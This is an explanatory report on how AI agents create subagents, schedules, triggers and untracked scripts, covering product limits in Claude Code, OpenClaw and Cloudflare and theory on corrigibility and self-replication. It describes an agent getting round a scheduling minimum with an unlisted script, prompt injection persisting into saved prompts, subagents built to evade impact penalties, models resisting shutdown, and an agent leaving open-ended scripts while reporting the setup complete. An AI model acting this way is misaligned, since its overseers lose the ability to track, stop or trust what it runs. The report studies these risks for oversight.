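# Controlling AI agents that create other automations, schedules and agents

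## How an agent comes to create jobs, triggers and other agents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it edit files, run commands, search the web or send messages. Many agents can also create other agents, jobs that run on a schedule, and triggers that start a new run when a particular event happens. These can outlast the conversation they came from, and can spend money or act with a person's credentials (passwords, keys and logged-in accounts) after that person has stopped watching. To control them, somebody has to know that they exist and whose permission they run under, and be able to stop them.

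Much of the appeal of AI agents is that they can work unattended. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quoted the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis on waking up to eight hours of finished work, but also described early users who stayed half-awake to check on their agents. Vendors have since made it easier to leave an agent alone. In *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), the AI company Anthropic announced automations for its programming agent, Claude Code, that run on the company's infrastructure while the user's laptop is closed.

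### The loop

In Claude Code, as Anthropic describes it, the user types a request and the model answers with a call to a tool, such as a command to run. The program around the model, its framework, carries out the call and returns the result, and the model picks its next call in the light of that result. A request to fix failing tests might lead it to run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the source files involved, and run the tests again. No programmer laid down that order of steps. ("Picks" and "decides" are shorthand for what the model's output selects.)

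The agent can run any command the user could run, within the permissions the user sets. It can use these commands to edit code, start programs that keep running, change the machine's scheduled jobs and rent servers.

Suppose an engineer named Ines types "watch this service and tell me if it fails" into Claude Code on her laptop. The service is her company's online checkout. The agent has three ways to turn that request into something that acts later, and it could use all three in one afternoon.

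### Starting a subagent

The agent has no information yet on what failure looks like for this checkout. So it starts a subagent (an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task) and assigns it the logs and configuration files.

The parent agent calls a tool and writes a short message describing the task. The framework opens a fresh context window (the text a model has in front of it) containing that message, and the subagent works in its own loop from there. Anthropic notes that the parent sees only the final result and none of the tool calls in between, so it has to rely on the subagent's account of the work. The framework doesn't ask Ines for permission to launch the subagent, but it checks each of the subagent's tool calls against her rules. A subagent can start subagents of its own, and Anthropic warns that one running in the background can leave a command running after its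 turn ends. Ines's subagent leaves behind a command that follows the checkout's log as new lines arrive.

The logs are also a hazard because they contain text that strangers typed into the checkout. One of those strangers may have attempted prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent will take it as an instruction. Claude Code scans each subagent's report for certain patterns that imitate its own messages or mention permission settings, and marks the report as carrying no authority from the user. The scan does not determine whether the text is malicious.

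Subagents leave the best records of anything an agent creates. *Sub-agents*, a developer guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a design in which subagents form a tree. Each subagent can look up its path from the top of the tree, a parent can list its children with their creation times, and stopping a child also stops that child's own children. But these subagents can also schedule their own callbacks, so the tree can contain work that has not started yet.

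### Registering a schedule or a trigger

To keep watching the service after reading its logs once, the agent needs a scheduled job, which is an instruction that a computer stores and runs later or repeatedly without anyone asking again. The standard Unix scheduler is cron, and programmers use the name loosely for any schedule in its format, which has five fields for minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. For example, "0 9 * * 1-5" means 9 a.m. on weekdays. Ines doesn't have to write this herself, because the model converts a phrase like "every hour" into a cron expression.

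How long the job lasts depends on where it runs. Anthropic ties its simplest schedules to the session, so they fire only while Claude Code is running. Closing the terminal stops them, but resuming the conversation restores any that have not expired. According to Anthropic, a desktop task needs the app open and the computer awake, while a cloud task runs even when the computer is off. Ines wants to know about an outage even at three in the morning, so the agent proposes a cloud task. She answers a few questions, and the agent saves an hourly job with the instruction to check the checkout and message her on Slack if it has failed.

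The saved job consists of a prompt, one or more code repositories and a set of connections to outside services. Each time it fires, a new agent session starts with its own shell. Anthropic ties each job to one person's account, and anything the job does through those services appears under that person's name. Any code changes it makes carry Ines's GitHub identity.

The agent then adds a trigger that also starts a check whenever a developer merges new code into the checkout's repository on GitHub. The trigger uses a webhook, a web address that starts a program or an agent run when another system sends it a message. A monitoring system could start the same task by sending an alert and a secret token to the task's own address. Anyone who obtains the token can send text to the task, so Claude Code labels this text as untrusted data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it unless the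 saved prompt allows it.

Each new session treats the saved prompt as its assignment, although the prompt cannot count as Ines's approval for particular actions during the run. So if an injected instruction from the logs got into the prompt when the agent wrote it, later runs would treat that instruction as part of the assignment, not as suspicious text from outside.

Some agents can arrange future work without registering a job. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent on one's own machine, has a heartbeat, a periodic wake-up that gives the agent a turn even when nobody has written to it. In the version studied in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), the program prompted the agent every 30 minutes by default to go through a checklist in a file. The agent could edit that file, so it could create recurring work by adding a line. This matters for reconstructing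 events later because, according to OpenClaw's *Automation* guide, scheduled jobs always create task records but heartbeat turns never do.

### Launching something the framework does not track

An hourly check is slow for a shop that loses sales every minute its checkout is down, and Anthropic's cloud scheduler rejects anything more frequent. The agent writes a short script that tests the checkout every minute and posts to Slack when the checkout doesn't respond. It starts the script on a company server that Ines can log into, and adds a line to the server's crontab, cron's list of jobs, to restart the script if it stops. It also rents a small virtual machine through the company's cloud account and puts a second copy of the script there to check that customers outside the company network can reach the shop.

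The framework records all of this as a few shell commands that finished without error. The commands appear in the conversation's transcript, but the framework's list of running tasks has no entry for the scripts, the crontab line or the rented machine.

The agent did have a tracked alternative for part of the job. Anthropic (2026) added a tool to Claude Code that starts a background watcher and feeds its events into the conversation. Claude Code also lists background commands that the agent starts through the framework, so the user can stop them. But tracked commands can still run with few limits. Anthropic sets no time limit on background commands in a local session, and in Docker's *Background Jobs Tool* such jobs run with the same access as the agent. If a command passes work to another scheduler or machine, the framework's list does not include that work.

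Shapira and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents unrestricted shell access and had twenty researchers probe them over two weeks. When one researcher asked an agent to monitor a file, the agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

### The family tree

By the evening, Ines has typed one request and answered a few questions. The table lists what now exists. Everything below the first row is a descendant of the main agent, meaning the agent created it directly or through something else it had created.

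| What exists | What created it | Whose credentials it uses | After Ines closes the chat and shuts the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Ines's request | Ines's, on her laptop | Stops; the transcript stays on disk |
| Subagent that read the logs | Main agent | Ines's, under the same permission rules | Has already finished |
| Command following the log | Subagent | Ines's, on her laptop | Stops |
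| Hourly cloud task with its GitHub trigger | Main agent | Ines's Claude, GitHub and Slack accounts | Remains |
| Each run of the cloud task | The schedule or the trigger | The same accounts | New runs keep starting |
| Script on the company server | Main agent | Ines's server account, and a Slack key inside the script | Remains |
| Crontab line | Main agent | Ines's server account | Remains, and restarts the script |
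| Rented machine with the second script | Main agent | The company's cloud account, and another copy of the Slack key | Remains, and costs money every hour |

Each item is a defensible response to the request, and a careful engineer might have built much the same thing by hand. But that engineer would probably remember the rented machine, while Ines may never have noticed it among the commands scrolling past. If she later wants to stop the alerts and deletes the cloud task, the two scripts will keep sending messages. If she kills the script on the server, cron will start it again.

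A job or agent that still runs after its creator has ended, or after its owner has left, is an orphan. Everything in the table that survived the end of the session is therefore an orphan. The cloud task is the least serious case, since it still has an owner, who can switch it off from a web page. The scripts would become a harder problem if Ines changed employers, because her successor would have no particular reason to look for them and they depend on [credentials that carry her authority](#).

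### The same problem in operating systems

Operating systems dealt with a version of this long ago. On a Unix-like system, a running program is called a process. Processes can start other processes, and the system records each child's parent. Parents often end before their children. According to Linux man-pages' *_exit, _Exit* (2026), the children then pass to a process called init, or to the nearest "subreaper", a process that has registered for that role. Claude Code has a small counterpart. In some configurations, a subagent can outlast the subagent that started it, and it then reports to the main conversation.

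Cron is about as old. It appeared in the Unix family in the 1970s and can do almost anything a person can do by hand from the shell, according to O'Reilly's *cron*, a chapter from a handbook for Linux administrators. Commands run under the user who owns the crontab, according to the manual page *crontab(5)*, so every job has a recorded owner, though that owner may have forgotten it. Similarly, adoption by init gives every orphaned process a recorded parent, but the record doesn't show whether anyone still wants the process to run.

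An agent decides at run time what to create and why, whereas an ordinary program starts child processes at points a programmer wrote into its code, which somebody can read beforehand. Ines's agent chose a rented machine partway through the task, based on her request and whatever it had read by then. If its reasons survive anywhere, they are in the transcript on her laptop, since the crontab line holds only a time and a command.

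Shapira and colleagues expected their agents to use heartbeats and cron jobs on their own initiative to pursue long-term goals, but the agents very rarely did. They asked people for instructions instead, even when told to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling in OpenClaw may explain part of this, but the researchers saw no change after they fixed their setup. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, models from early 2026, so newer ones may well behave differently. In that study, lasting processes came from agents that did more than an ordinary request called for, much as Ines's agent did.

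This creates three risks. Processes, schedules and rented machines can accumulate because nobody removes them after each request. An organization may no longer know which agents, jobs and triggers are running in its name, because agents create them faster than people record them or by routes that no framework tracks. And the agents and automations created this way can keep acting unmonitored, repeating a mistake or an injected instruction until someone notices the effects.

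## Theory: why limits on an agent must also bind what it creates

If Ines tells her agent to stop, it stops, but the cloud task, the two scripts and the crontab line keep running because her instruction reached only the agent. AI theorists described this problem about a decade before agents like hers existed. They were considering much more capable machines, and they assumed an agent that pursues a fixed goal as well as it can, so some of their conclusions may not apply to Ines's agent.

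### The successor argument

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what it would take to build an AI system that lets its programmers correct it. They called such a system corrigible, and they studied the crudest correction available, a button that shuts the system down. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep people away from the button, since it can achieve more of the goal by staying on. The task was to find a goal that meets five requirements:

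1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to do so.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Without the requirement about successors, an agent's obedience to shutdown commands would achieve little. The agent could build a machine that has no shutdown button, then shut down on command while the machine continued the work.

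In the paper's model, the agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. It chooses the action with the highest expected score under a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. One utility function scores ordinary work and another scores shutting down properly. Combining them is difficult because scoring a proper shutdown too low gives the agent a reason to keep people from pressing the button, while scoring it too high gives the agent a reason to alarm them into pressing it.

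Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had devised a technique called utility indifference that removes the simplest versions of both incentives. It adds a correction to the shutdown score:

correction = expected work score if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown score if somebody does

Each possible first action has its own correction, so whatever the agent does first, it expects the same total with or without a press. It will shut down on command, and it won't give up any of that total to change the odds of a press.

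The correction also removes any reason for the agent to build successors that can be stopped. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software that runs the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machinery stops safely when somebody presses the button, but this takes a little extra effort. The numbers below are invented to show what happens.

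| | Machinery that halts on command | Machinery that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Work score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The agent builds the machinery that doesn't halt, because that choice scores one point more whether or not anybody presses the button, since the correction fully offsets the thousand-point penalty. Soares and colleagues proved that the result holds however small the gain and however large the penalty.

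This agent doesn't resist shutdown, but it leaves the machinery running because making the machinery stoppable would have used resources without benefiting the agent. Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives an example in which the agent lacks a reason to choose the stoppable design even when both designs cost the same. An agent running a car factory can build a second assembly line under a subagent that obeys a stop signal or under one that can't process the signal. If the agent hasn't been made indifferent to the stop button, it considers what will happen after the button is pressed, so it has a reason to avoid the unstoppable line. Making it indifferent removes that reason.

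Agents have their own reasons to keep control of what they build. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant point out that an agent has to keep any intelligent subsystem weak, contained or fully aligned with its goals. But that makes the subsystem serve the agent, which doesn't help the programmers if the agent's goals give it no reason to care about their shutdown button.

Soares and colleagues rejected fixes such as penalizing an agent for building anything without a shutdown button, because these penalties give the agent a reason to search for things that fall just outside the programmers' definition. Telling the agent to keep its creations stoppable above all else doesn't work either, since it might then use its resources to check repeatedly that they would stop. The paper left open how much effort an agent should put into keeping its creations stoppable.

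Later work has made progress by making stronger assumptions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lets the agent refuse any correction to itself or its descendants without penalty, then calculates its reward as though it had refused, plus a small bonus if it accepted. The agent therefore loses nothing by building descendants that people can correct. The method also penalizes building descendants that people can't correct, by more than the agent could possibly gain. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such descendants. For the short term, Hudson suggests approximating the list with actions that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. That list would omit adding a line to a crontab, which creates an automation without training anything.

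*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five separate objectives, with deference to humans at the top and the task itself at the bottom. For agents that spawn others, this ranking puts an upper limit on the probability of a safety failure, even if the agents have learned the objectives imperfectly. But Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an agent that an attacker has arbitrarily modified will ever break its safety requirements, although checks over a limited period remain feasible.

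### Penalties that miss a subagent

Another line of research tried to limit an agent's power whatever its goal. Alex Turner and colleagues proposed measuring power by how well the agent could achieve a range of test goals if it tried. On each turn, the agent pays a penalty for the difference its action makes:

penalty = sum over the test goals of | how well it could achieve the goal after acting − how well it could after doing nothing |

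In early 2020 Armstrong published a series of posts arguing that an agent could get around this by building another agent. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* gives the simplest example. A robot in a long corridor earns a reward for reaching a blue button. Alcoves along the corridor hold teleporters, and a robot that enters one can go anywhere from then on, which stands for becoming very powerful. The test goal is to reach a red button that only a teleporting robot could get to. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter, and any change in that distance changes how soon it could reach the red button, which incurs a penalty. If the penalty is heavy enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter, and reaches the blue button without having gained any power.

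Now suppose spare parts are within reach. The robot builds a second robot without moving closer to a teleporter or further from one, so it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing on every later turn, so the two terms in the formula are equal and the penalty stays at zero. The second robot walks into a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. The plan is worthwhile whenever building the second robot takes sufficiently less time than walking. A commenter asked how the first robot would collect its reward, and Armstrong answered that if the first robot had to be at the button in person, the second could carry it there.

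Adding the subagent's power to the sum would help, but the formula would then need a definition of a subagent. Armstrong's fuller account, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), replaces the second robot with a boulder that the first one sets rolling. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it tried, but it can do the job just as well. Like the boulder, Ines's scripts don't decide anything, so a control that covers only "agents" would miss them.

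The post also shows that the first robot can escape the penalty only by giving up some control over the second. If the second robot obeyed orders, the first could reach the red button through it, and the second's power would count toward the first's penalty. A badly designed limit on power can therefore reward an agent for creating things it can't call back.

Penalties for losing an ability hold up better, at least when the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted. In one of Armstrong's variants, the robot has to give its own legs to the subagent. It can then no longer reach the red button, so it is penalized unless the subagent will go there on request. This tentatively suggests that rules about descendants should name an ability that somebody must keep, such as the ability to stop every job. Armstrong's result is about an ability that the agent keeps, so applying it to Ines is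 an extrapolation.

Turner accepted the problem and called the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge for this kind of research. Another commenter blamed the use of a formula that treats humans and subagents alike. If a couple's son breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on his age and much else, and the commenter expected that a robust measure would need similar detail. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. Turner later tried to fix the problem by measuring the agent's ability to achieve its own main goal, which is harder to disguise. Armstrong replied that the penalty would still vanish once the parent did nothing and left the work to its subagent. Someone may still find a general formula, but the commenter's approach looks more useful for a company that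 needs to know whose job is running on its server, because the company has to determine who is responsible.

### The race between creation and removal

A descendant that can create further descendants raises a question of numbers. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider an AI system that earns money, buys computing power and copies itself without human help. They describe four levels of independence:

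- At level 1, a human supplies the accounts and the computing power.
- At level 2, the agent earns at least as much as it spends, but still depends on a particular host or account.
- At level 3, it can start copies elsewhere, and its line becomes hard to end once the spawn rate exceeds the takedown rate.
- At level 4, it also changes its own code and strategy when platforms change their rules.

The condition at level 3 is an inequality between two rates. We can see what it implies using a birth-and-death process, the standard model of a population whose members multiply and disappear at random. The rates here are illustrative, not measured from any real agent.

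Suppose each running instance creates 3 new instances a day on average, and people remove each instance at a rate of 2 a day, so that an instance lasts half a day on average. Let q be the probability that the line descending from one instance eventually dies out. The next thing to happen to that instance is a removal with probability 2/5 or a creation with probability 3/5. A removal ends the line. A creation leaves two instances, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q × q if they are independent. So

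q = 2/5 + 3/5 × q²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is the correct probability when creation outpaces removal. One instance's line therefore dies out with probability 2/3, but if ten instances are running, the probability that all ten lines die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. The expected number of instances multiplies by about 2.7 every day.

With the rates reversed, at 2 creations and 3 removals, extinction is certain. Ten initial instances and all their descendants have about a 99.7% chance of being gone within a week. When creation is faster than removal, removing instances early matters a great deal, because a single instance and its descendants will probably die out, but ten instances and their descendants almost certainly won't all do so.

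The model overestimates people's capacity to remove instances in one way, because it assumes that their effort grows with the population. If they can remove only 20 instances a day in total, seven instances that each create 3 a day will already outpace them. The model also treats removals as independent, which underestimates what people can do, since one action can often remove many instances at once. If every copy runs on machines rented through the same cloud account, closing the account ends them all.

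Removal also depends on somebody knowing that a descendant exists. If it is missing from the inventory (the organization's list of agents, jobs and triggers running in its name), nobody has a reason to look for it. Its removal rate is then close to zero unless it fails, runs out of money or loses its credentials. Suppose people find such a descendant by accident after 1,000 days on average. If it creates just one successor a year, creation outpaces removal, and the chance that its line dies out is about 37%. Removing listed instances more quickly would not change this.

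Unlisted jobs can also pile up when they create nothing themselves. If a company's agents leave behind five unlisted jobs a day and each lasts 200 days, about 1,000 will be running at any time. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) similarly proves that the number of unauthorized copies can grow without limit, even when each one's line is certain to die out, if a growing authorized population keeps producing more.

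The rate at which agents create more agents may depend on how many there already are. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that break into computers to run more agents. If each agent works alone, whether the population grows or shrinks doesn't depend on its size. If they collaborate, larger groups are more likely to succeed, so there can be a critical size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and make no precise predictions from it. But if it is roughly right, a safety test on a handful of agents is weak evidence about how safe thousands of them would be.

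### How far this applies to present agents

Most current agents don't fit these assumptions well. Soares and colleagues noted that simple agents are easy to shut down, and that the problem they describe arises only once an agent can consider options such as building successors without a shutdown button. Qu and colleagues assume an agent that pursues a fixed goal set by its developer, such as earning money for as long as possible. Their argument also requires the agent to cover its own costs, which in April 2026 they thought agents couldn't yet do reliably. An agent can complete paid work and still spend more on computing and tools than it earns.

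In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether capable agents would resist shutdown, at least where continuing to run would lead to catastrophe. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and staying switched on needn't serve them all. Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence thin. In the most thorough study, three of thirteen models kept solving maths problems in at least 88% of trials after a warning that the next request would shut them down. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in two of them and to 72% in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The thirteen-model study measured whether a model went on answering questions, so it provides no evidence about jobs a model might leave behind.

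Thorstad adds that an agent that cares about human preferences would take an urgent shutdown request as a sign that continuing could do serious harm. But Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had already warned that an agent with a wrong model of those preferences may ignore the request, and may also have an incentive to build subagents that ignore it.

Thorstad's objections are weaker against the successor argument, which requires only that an agent has no reason to take care over what it creates. Language models don't maximize a utility function like the one in the proofs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But Ines asked for a warning when the checkout fails, and an agent can fully satisfy that request without giving its scripts an end date. Shapira and colleagues' agents rarely scheduled work unasked, yet one left two open-ended scripts behind after a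 simple monitoring request. If agents create things mostly in response to requests, the creation rate depends on the requests and on how the agents carry them out. We can't derive that rate from theory, or how long the results last, but we can show that a limit on the agent alone doesn't stop its descendants from continuing, whatever the agent's motives.

Ines's agent is at level 1, where Qu and colleagues consider termination trivial because shutting down the process or revoking the credentials halts the agent. That holds for the agent on her laptop. To stop its descendants, somebody would first have to work out which credentials they use. Revoking the Slack key would stop both scripts from posting, but the rented machine would keep running at the company's expense until somebody found it or closed the cloud account.

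## What current agent products allow and what they cap

Ines's agent ran into only one of Claude Code's limits, the one-hour minimum interval for cloud schedules, and used a script to get around it. Everything else it created was well within the limits. Vendors changed their limits several times during 2026, so each figure below includes the date of its source documentation.

### Limits on subagents

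Spawn depth is the number of generations of subagents that may exist below the main agent. Fan-out is the number of children each agent may have. Vendors can also cap how many subagents run at once. The table's figures come from Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* and the Cloudflare guide to sub-agents.

| | Claude Code (November 2026) | OpenClaw (September 2026) | Cloudflare's agent platform (June 2026) |
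|---|---|---|---|
| Spawn depth | 3 by default; the user can change it | 5 by default, which is also the maximum | Children can create children |
| Fan-out | No separate cap | 5 active children per agent by default, 20 at most | Open-ended |
| Running at once | 20 per session by default | 8 by default | Children run in parallel |
| Total over time | No cap | No cap listed | Open-ended |
| Lifetime | Until the task ends; optional limit on turns | Until the task ends; optional timeout | Until the parent deletes it |
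| How to list them | Task list and a tree on screen | A command that shows live and recently ended children | Each parent can list its children |
| How to stop them | The user selects one and stops it | Stopping a parent also stops its descendants | Stopping or deleting a parent reaches its descendants |
| Whose credentials | The user's, under inherited permission rules | The agent's own, with shared ones as a fallback | Whatever the developer's program holds |

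OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also has a setting for the maximum depth, according to a June 2026 guide from Kno2gether.

Claude Code has a cap of 20 running subagents, with several exceptions. When 20 are running, it refuses the model's next request for a new one and instructs the model not to retry. But it doesn't check the cap when the model resumes a finished subagent, so resumed subagents can push the count past 20. It also never blocks a copy of the conversation that the user splits off by hand, and it doesn't enforce the cap in sessions that use ultracode mode.

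Claude Code has separate rules for workflows and agent teams. Anthropic introduced workflows in May 2026 to run tens to hundreds of agents in the background. Since July, the default guidance to the model has been to use fewer than 15 agents, but Claude Code doesn't enforce this. Teams consist of full Claude Code sessions that work in parallel and message each other. They have no hard limit on membership, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. Anthropic leaves teams off by default and doesn't let a teammate start its own teammates. Once a user turns teams on, though, a subagent usually starts as a teammate if the model gives it a name. Claude Code doesn't ask for confirmation, so a team can form without anyone requesting one.

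Claude Code also restricts which subagents can schedule work. Most subagents run in the background, where they don't get the tools for creating scheduled tasks. They keep shell access, so they could still add a line to a crontab if the user's permission rules allow the command. Teammates keep the scheduling tools.

Permissions mostly pass from parent to child, but in Claude Code a child's permissions can also extend to its parent. If a background subagent asks Ines for permission and she grants it for the session, Claude Code applies the grant to the whole session, including the main conversation.

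In OpenClaw, even a subagent that runs under a different agent's identity can fall back on the shared credentials, because OpenClaw doesn't yet support full isolation. Operators can also restrict tools based on who sent the request, and a subagent keeps a copy of those restrictions from when it was created. If the operator later tightens them, the subagent can keep working under the old ones, although changes to system-wide restrictions do reach it.

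### What stopping does

If the user stops a subagent in Claude Code, it stays stopped unless the user messages it again. If the model stopped the subagent, the model can restart it with a message. To shut down a teammate gracefully, the lead session sends it a request, which the teammate can reject with an explanation. The user can still stop a teammate from the panel that lists the teammates.

Cloudflare separates stopping a subagent from deleting it. A stopped subagent keeps its stored data and starts again the next time its parent calls it, while deleting it also erases the data. Each subagent can list only the schedules it owns, so a developer has to query every agent in the tree to find all the schedules.

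OpenClaw's stop command applies to every subagent under a conversation, including those started by other subagents. Since at least September, resetting a conversation also cancels its unfinished subagents. If OpenClaw can't cancel them all, it reports a failure and doesn't reset the conversation. Restarting the program is a less dependable way to stop subagents. In the May version, OpenClaw messaged subagents interrupted by a restart to tell them to continue, and it stopped trying to recover a subagent only after recovering it repeatedly within a short time.

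### What the caps add up to

OpenClaw's defaults of five levels and five children per agent look modest, but they multiply. If every agent above the last level has its full five children, the number of descendants is

5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905

All 3,905 descendants can be live, meaning unfinished, but only eight can run at once. The others wait for a free slot or for results from their own children. Depth accounts for most of the total, since the same fan-out permits only 5 descendants at a depth of 1 and 30 at a depth of 2. An operator who raises fan-out to its maximum of 20 permits 3,368,420 descendants at a depth of 5. Ordinary tasks are unlikely to come near these ceilings, but depth and fan-out limits barely restrain an agent that keeps delegating. In practice, the cap on running agents is the main restraint.

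Claude Code doesn't cap how many subagents each agent can start, but it allows at most 20 to run at once across the whole session, including those started by other subagents, apart from the exceptions above.

A concurrency cap limits how many agents can run at once but not the total over time, because each one that finishes frees a slot. If every subagent took five minutes, Claude Code's 20 slots could run 5,760 subagents a day, and OpenClaw's eight could run 2,304. A timeout keeps a stuck subagent from holding a slot forever but does little to limit the total. OpenClaw's sample settings include a 15-minute timeout, but in May OpenClaw imposed no timeout unless somebody had set one.

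A spending cap limits the total better. A user can set a maximum in dollars for a Claude Code session, and when the session reaches it, Claude Code refuses new subagents and stops those running in the background. Subscription usage limits now only pause unattended work by default. A session that hit the limit used to stay idle until its owner came back, but on August 17, 2026 Anthropic made Claude Code continue by itself once the limit resets, and users can turn this off.

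Each product also counts only its own agents. OpenClaw can start a programming agent, such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI, to do part of a task. OpenClaw can count the session it started, but not the 20 subagents that Claude Code may run inside that session. Even within Claude Code, Anthropic counts subagents per session, so an agent that starts a second session from the shell should get another 20.

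### Schedules

A scheduled job's lifetime matters more than its frequency. Anthropic's Claude Code allows up to 50 scheduled tasks per session. Seven days after it is created, a recurring task runs one last time and deletes itself, which limits how long a forgotten task can continue. Cloud tasks have a longer minimum interval between runs but do not expire.

The table compares the maximum number of runs each kind of job could produce. The heartbeat figure uses the 30-minute default from the version of OpenClaw in *Agents of Chaos*.

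| Job | Runs in a day | Runs in seven days | Runs in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code session task, every five minutes | 288 | 2,016 | 2,016, because it has expired |
| OpenClaw heartbeat, every 30 minutes | 48 | 336 | 17,520 |
| Claude Code cloud task, every hour | 24 | 168 | 8,760 |
| Ines's script, every minute | 1,440 | 10,080 | 525,600 |

After 84 days, the hourly cloud task has run as often as the five-minute task ever could.

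Session tasks will usually run less often than the table suggests. A task that comes due while the model is busy waits, and if it misses several runs, Claude Code runs it only once. Fifty tasks scheduled every five minutes would come due 100,800 times in a week, but they share one conversation. If each run took two minutes, the session could complete at most 5,040.

Anthropic advises users who want a task to last longer than the seven-day limit to cancel it and create it again before it expires. The model also has the tools to do this, so a task whose instructions include renewing itself could continue for as long as the session does.

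Claude Code can also repeat a task at intervals that the model chooses, between one minute and one hour. Until November 6, if the model finished a turn without scheduling the next one or ending the loop, Claude Code scheduled one more wake-up about 20 minutes later. Since then, the loop ends in that case unless the user restores the old behavior.

Limits on cloud tasks have become stricter in one way and looser in another. In April, Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* described a daily cap on how many runs an account could start, with one-off runs exempt. By November, Anthropic had replaced the cap with hourly limits that also cover one-off runs. Whether the new limits are stricter overall depends on how many runs they allow, but a misfiring trigger that reaches an hourly limit can start again within the hour, whereas a daily cap would have stopped it until the next day.

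Anthropic also loosened a restriction on where cloud tasks can push code. In April, a task could push only to branches with a "claude/" prefix, unless the user lifted the restriction for that repository. By November, the prefix was only the default, and a task's saved prompt could specify other branches. An organization that wants to enforce a restriction now has to set a rule in GitHub, and that rule doesn't apply to a task whose owner has permission to bypass it.

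Over the same period, Anthropic added supervision during runs. The April version had no approval prompts. In November, a run on Anthropic's cloud normally started in a mode where a second model checks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. If that model blocks enough of them, the run stops and waits for a person.

A new cloud task can read from and write to every outside service its owner has connected, unless the owner removes some. Ines's hourly check needs only Slack and the checkout's repository. If she has also connected her company's issue tracker and document store, each run can change those too. On November 3, Anthropic added a warning, with removal instructions, that appears when a task created from the command line receives connections the user didn't ask for.

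Ines can see her cloud tasks on a web page or list them from the command line, and she can pause or delete each one. An owner of her company's account can switch off cloud tasks for everybody, which also stops existing ones. If Ines's GitHub connection is missing when a run is due, the task skips its runs, and after 72 hours without a connection it turns off. This is probably the closest thing a cloud task has to an expiry date, but it only happens if somebody disconnects GitHub or the connection fails. Ines can ask the model to list or cancel her session tasks, or she can stop them all by disabling the scheduler.

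### How nesting became the default

At the start of 2026, subagents couldn't create subagents in either Claude Code or OpenClaw. OpenClaw added this as an option in February (AI Tools Aggregator, *OpenClaw v2026.2.15 Released*, 2026). In May it was still off by default, and OpenClaw recommended a depth of 2 for most uses. By September the default depth was 5. The limit on children per agent hadn't changed, so the maximum number of live descendants rose from 5 to 3,905 for users who kept the default settings.

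Anthropic allowed nesting in June, so abruptly that Claude Fast's *Claude Code Nested Subagents* found the official documentation still ruling it out in three places. Over the next two months, Anthropic turned nesting off and on again, and added and then removed a cap on the total. The reasons below come from Anthropic's release notes and its *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Change to Claude Code | Anthropic's stated reason |
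|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Subagents can create subagents, up to five levels deep | The depth cap prevents "runaway concurrent trees" |
| July 17 | At most 200 new subagents per session by default | To stop runaway delegation loops |
| July 21 | At most 20 running at once by default | So that one message can't start unlimited background agents |
| July 21 | Nesting off by default | None |
| July 24 | Nesting on again, three levels deep by default | None |
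| August 7 | Cap of 200 per session removed | So that long sessions no longer refuse new agents |

Anthropic argues for nesting because some delegated tasks split into parallel parts. Its example is a subagent that reviews code and starts a separate subagent to verify each problem it finds. OpenClaw gives a similar reason, describing a main agent that hands a job to a coordinator, which divides it among workers.

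The July entries suggest that nesting also caused trouble, although Anthropic published no figures on how often. On July 7 it had already made subagents less likely to hand their entire task to another subagent. This kind of handoff adds a level to the tree without getting any work done, and the user pays for the delegation again each time it's repeated. The release that turned nesting back on also introduced a new model, Claude Opus 5, but Anthropic didn't say whether the two were connected.

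Of these limits, only the cap of 200 bounded the total number of subagents a session could create. It was also the limit most likely to interrupt legitimate work. If 20 subagents ran at a time and each took five minutes, a session would use up all 200 in 50 minutes. A user could reset the count by clearing the conversation, but an unattended session has no user to do that. Removing the cap was therefore reasonable for people running long jobs, but it left Claude Code with no limit on the total per session.

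Anthropic evidently built its caps to keep trees of agents from growing too fast, since all its stated reasons for them concern runaway numbers. The caps do little to help anyone find out later what those agents left behind.

### What documentation can't show

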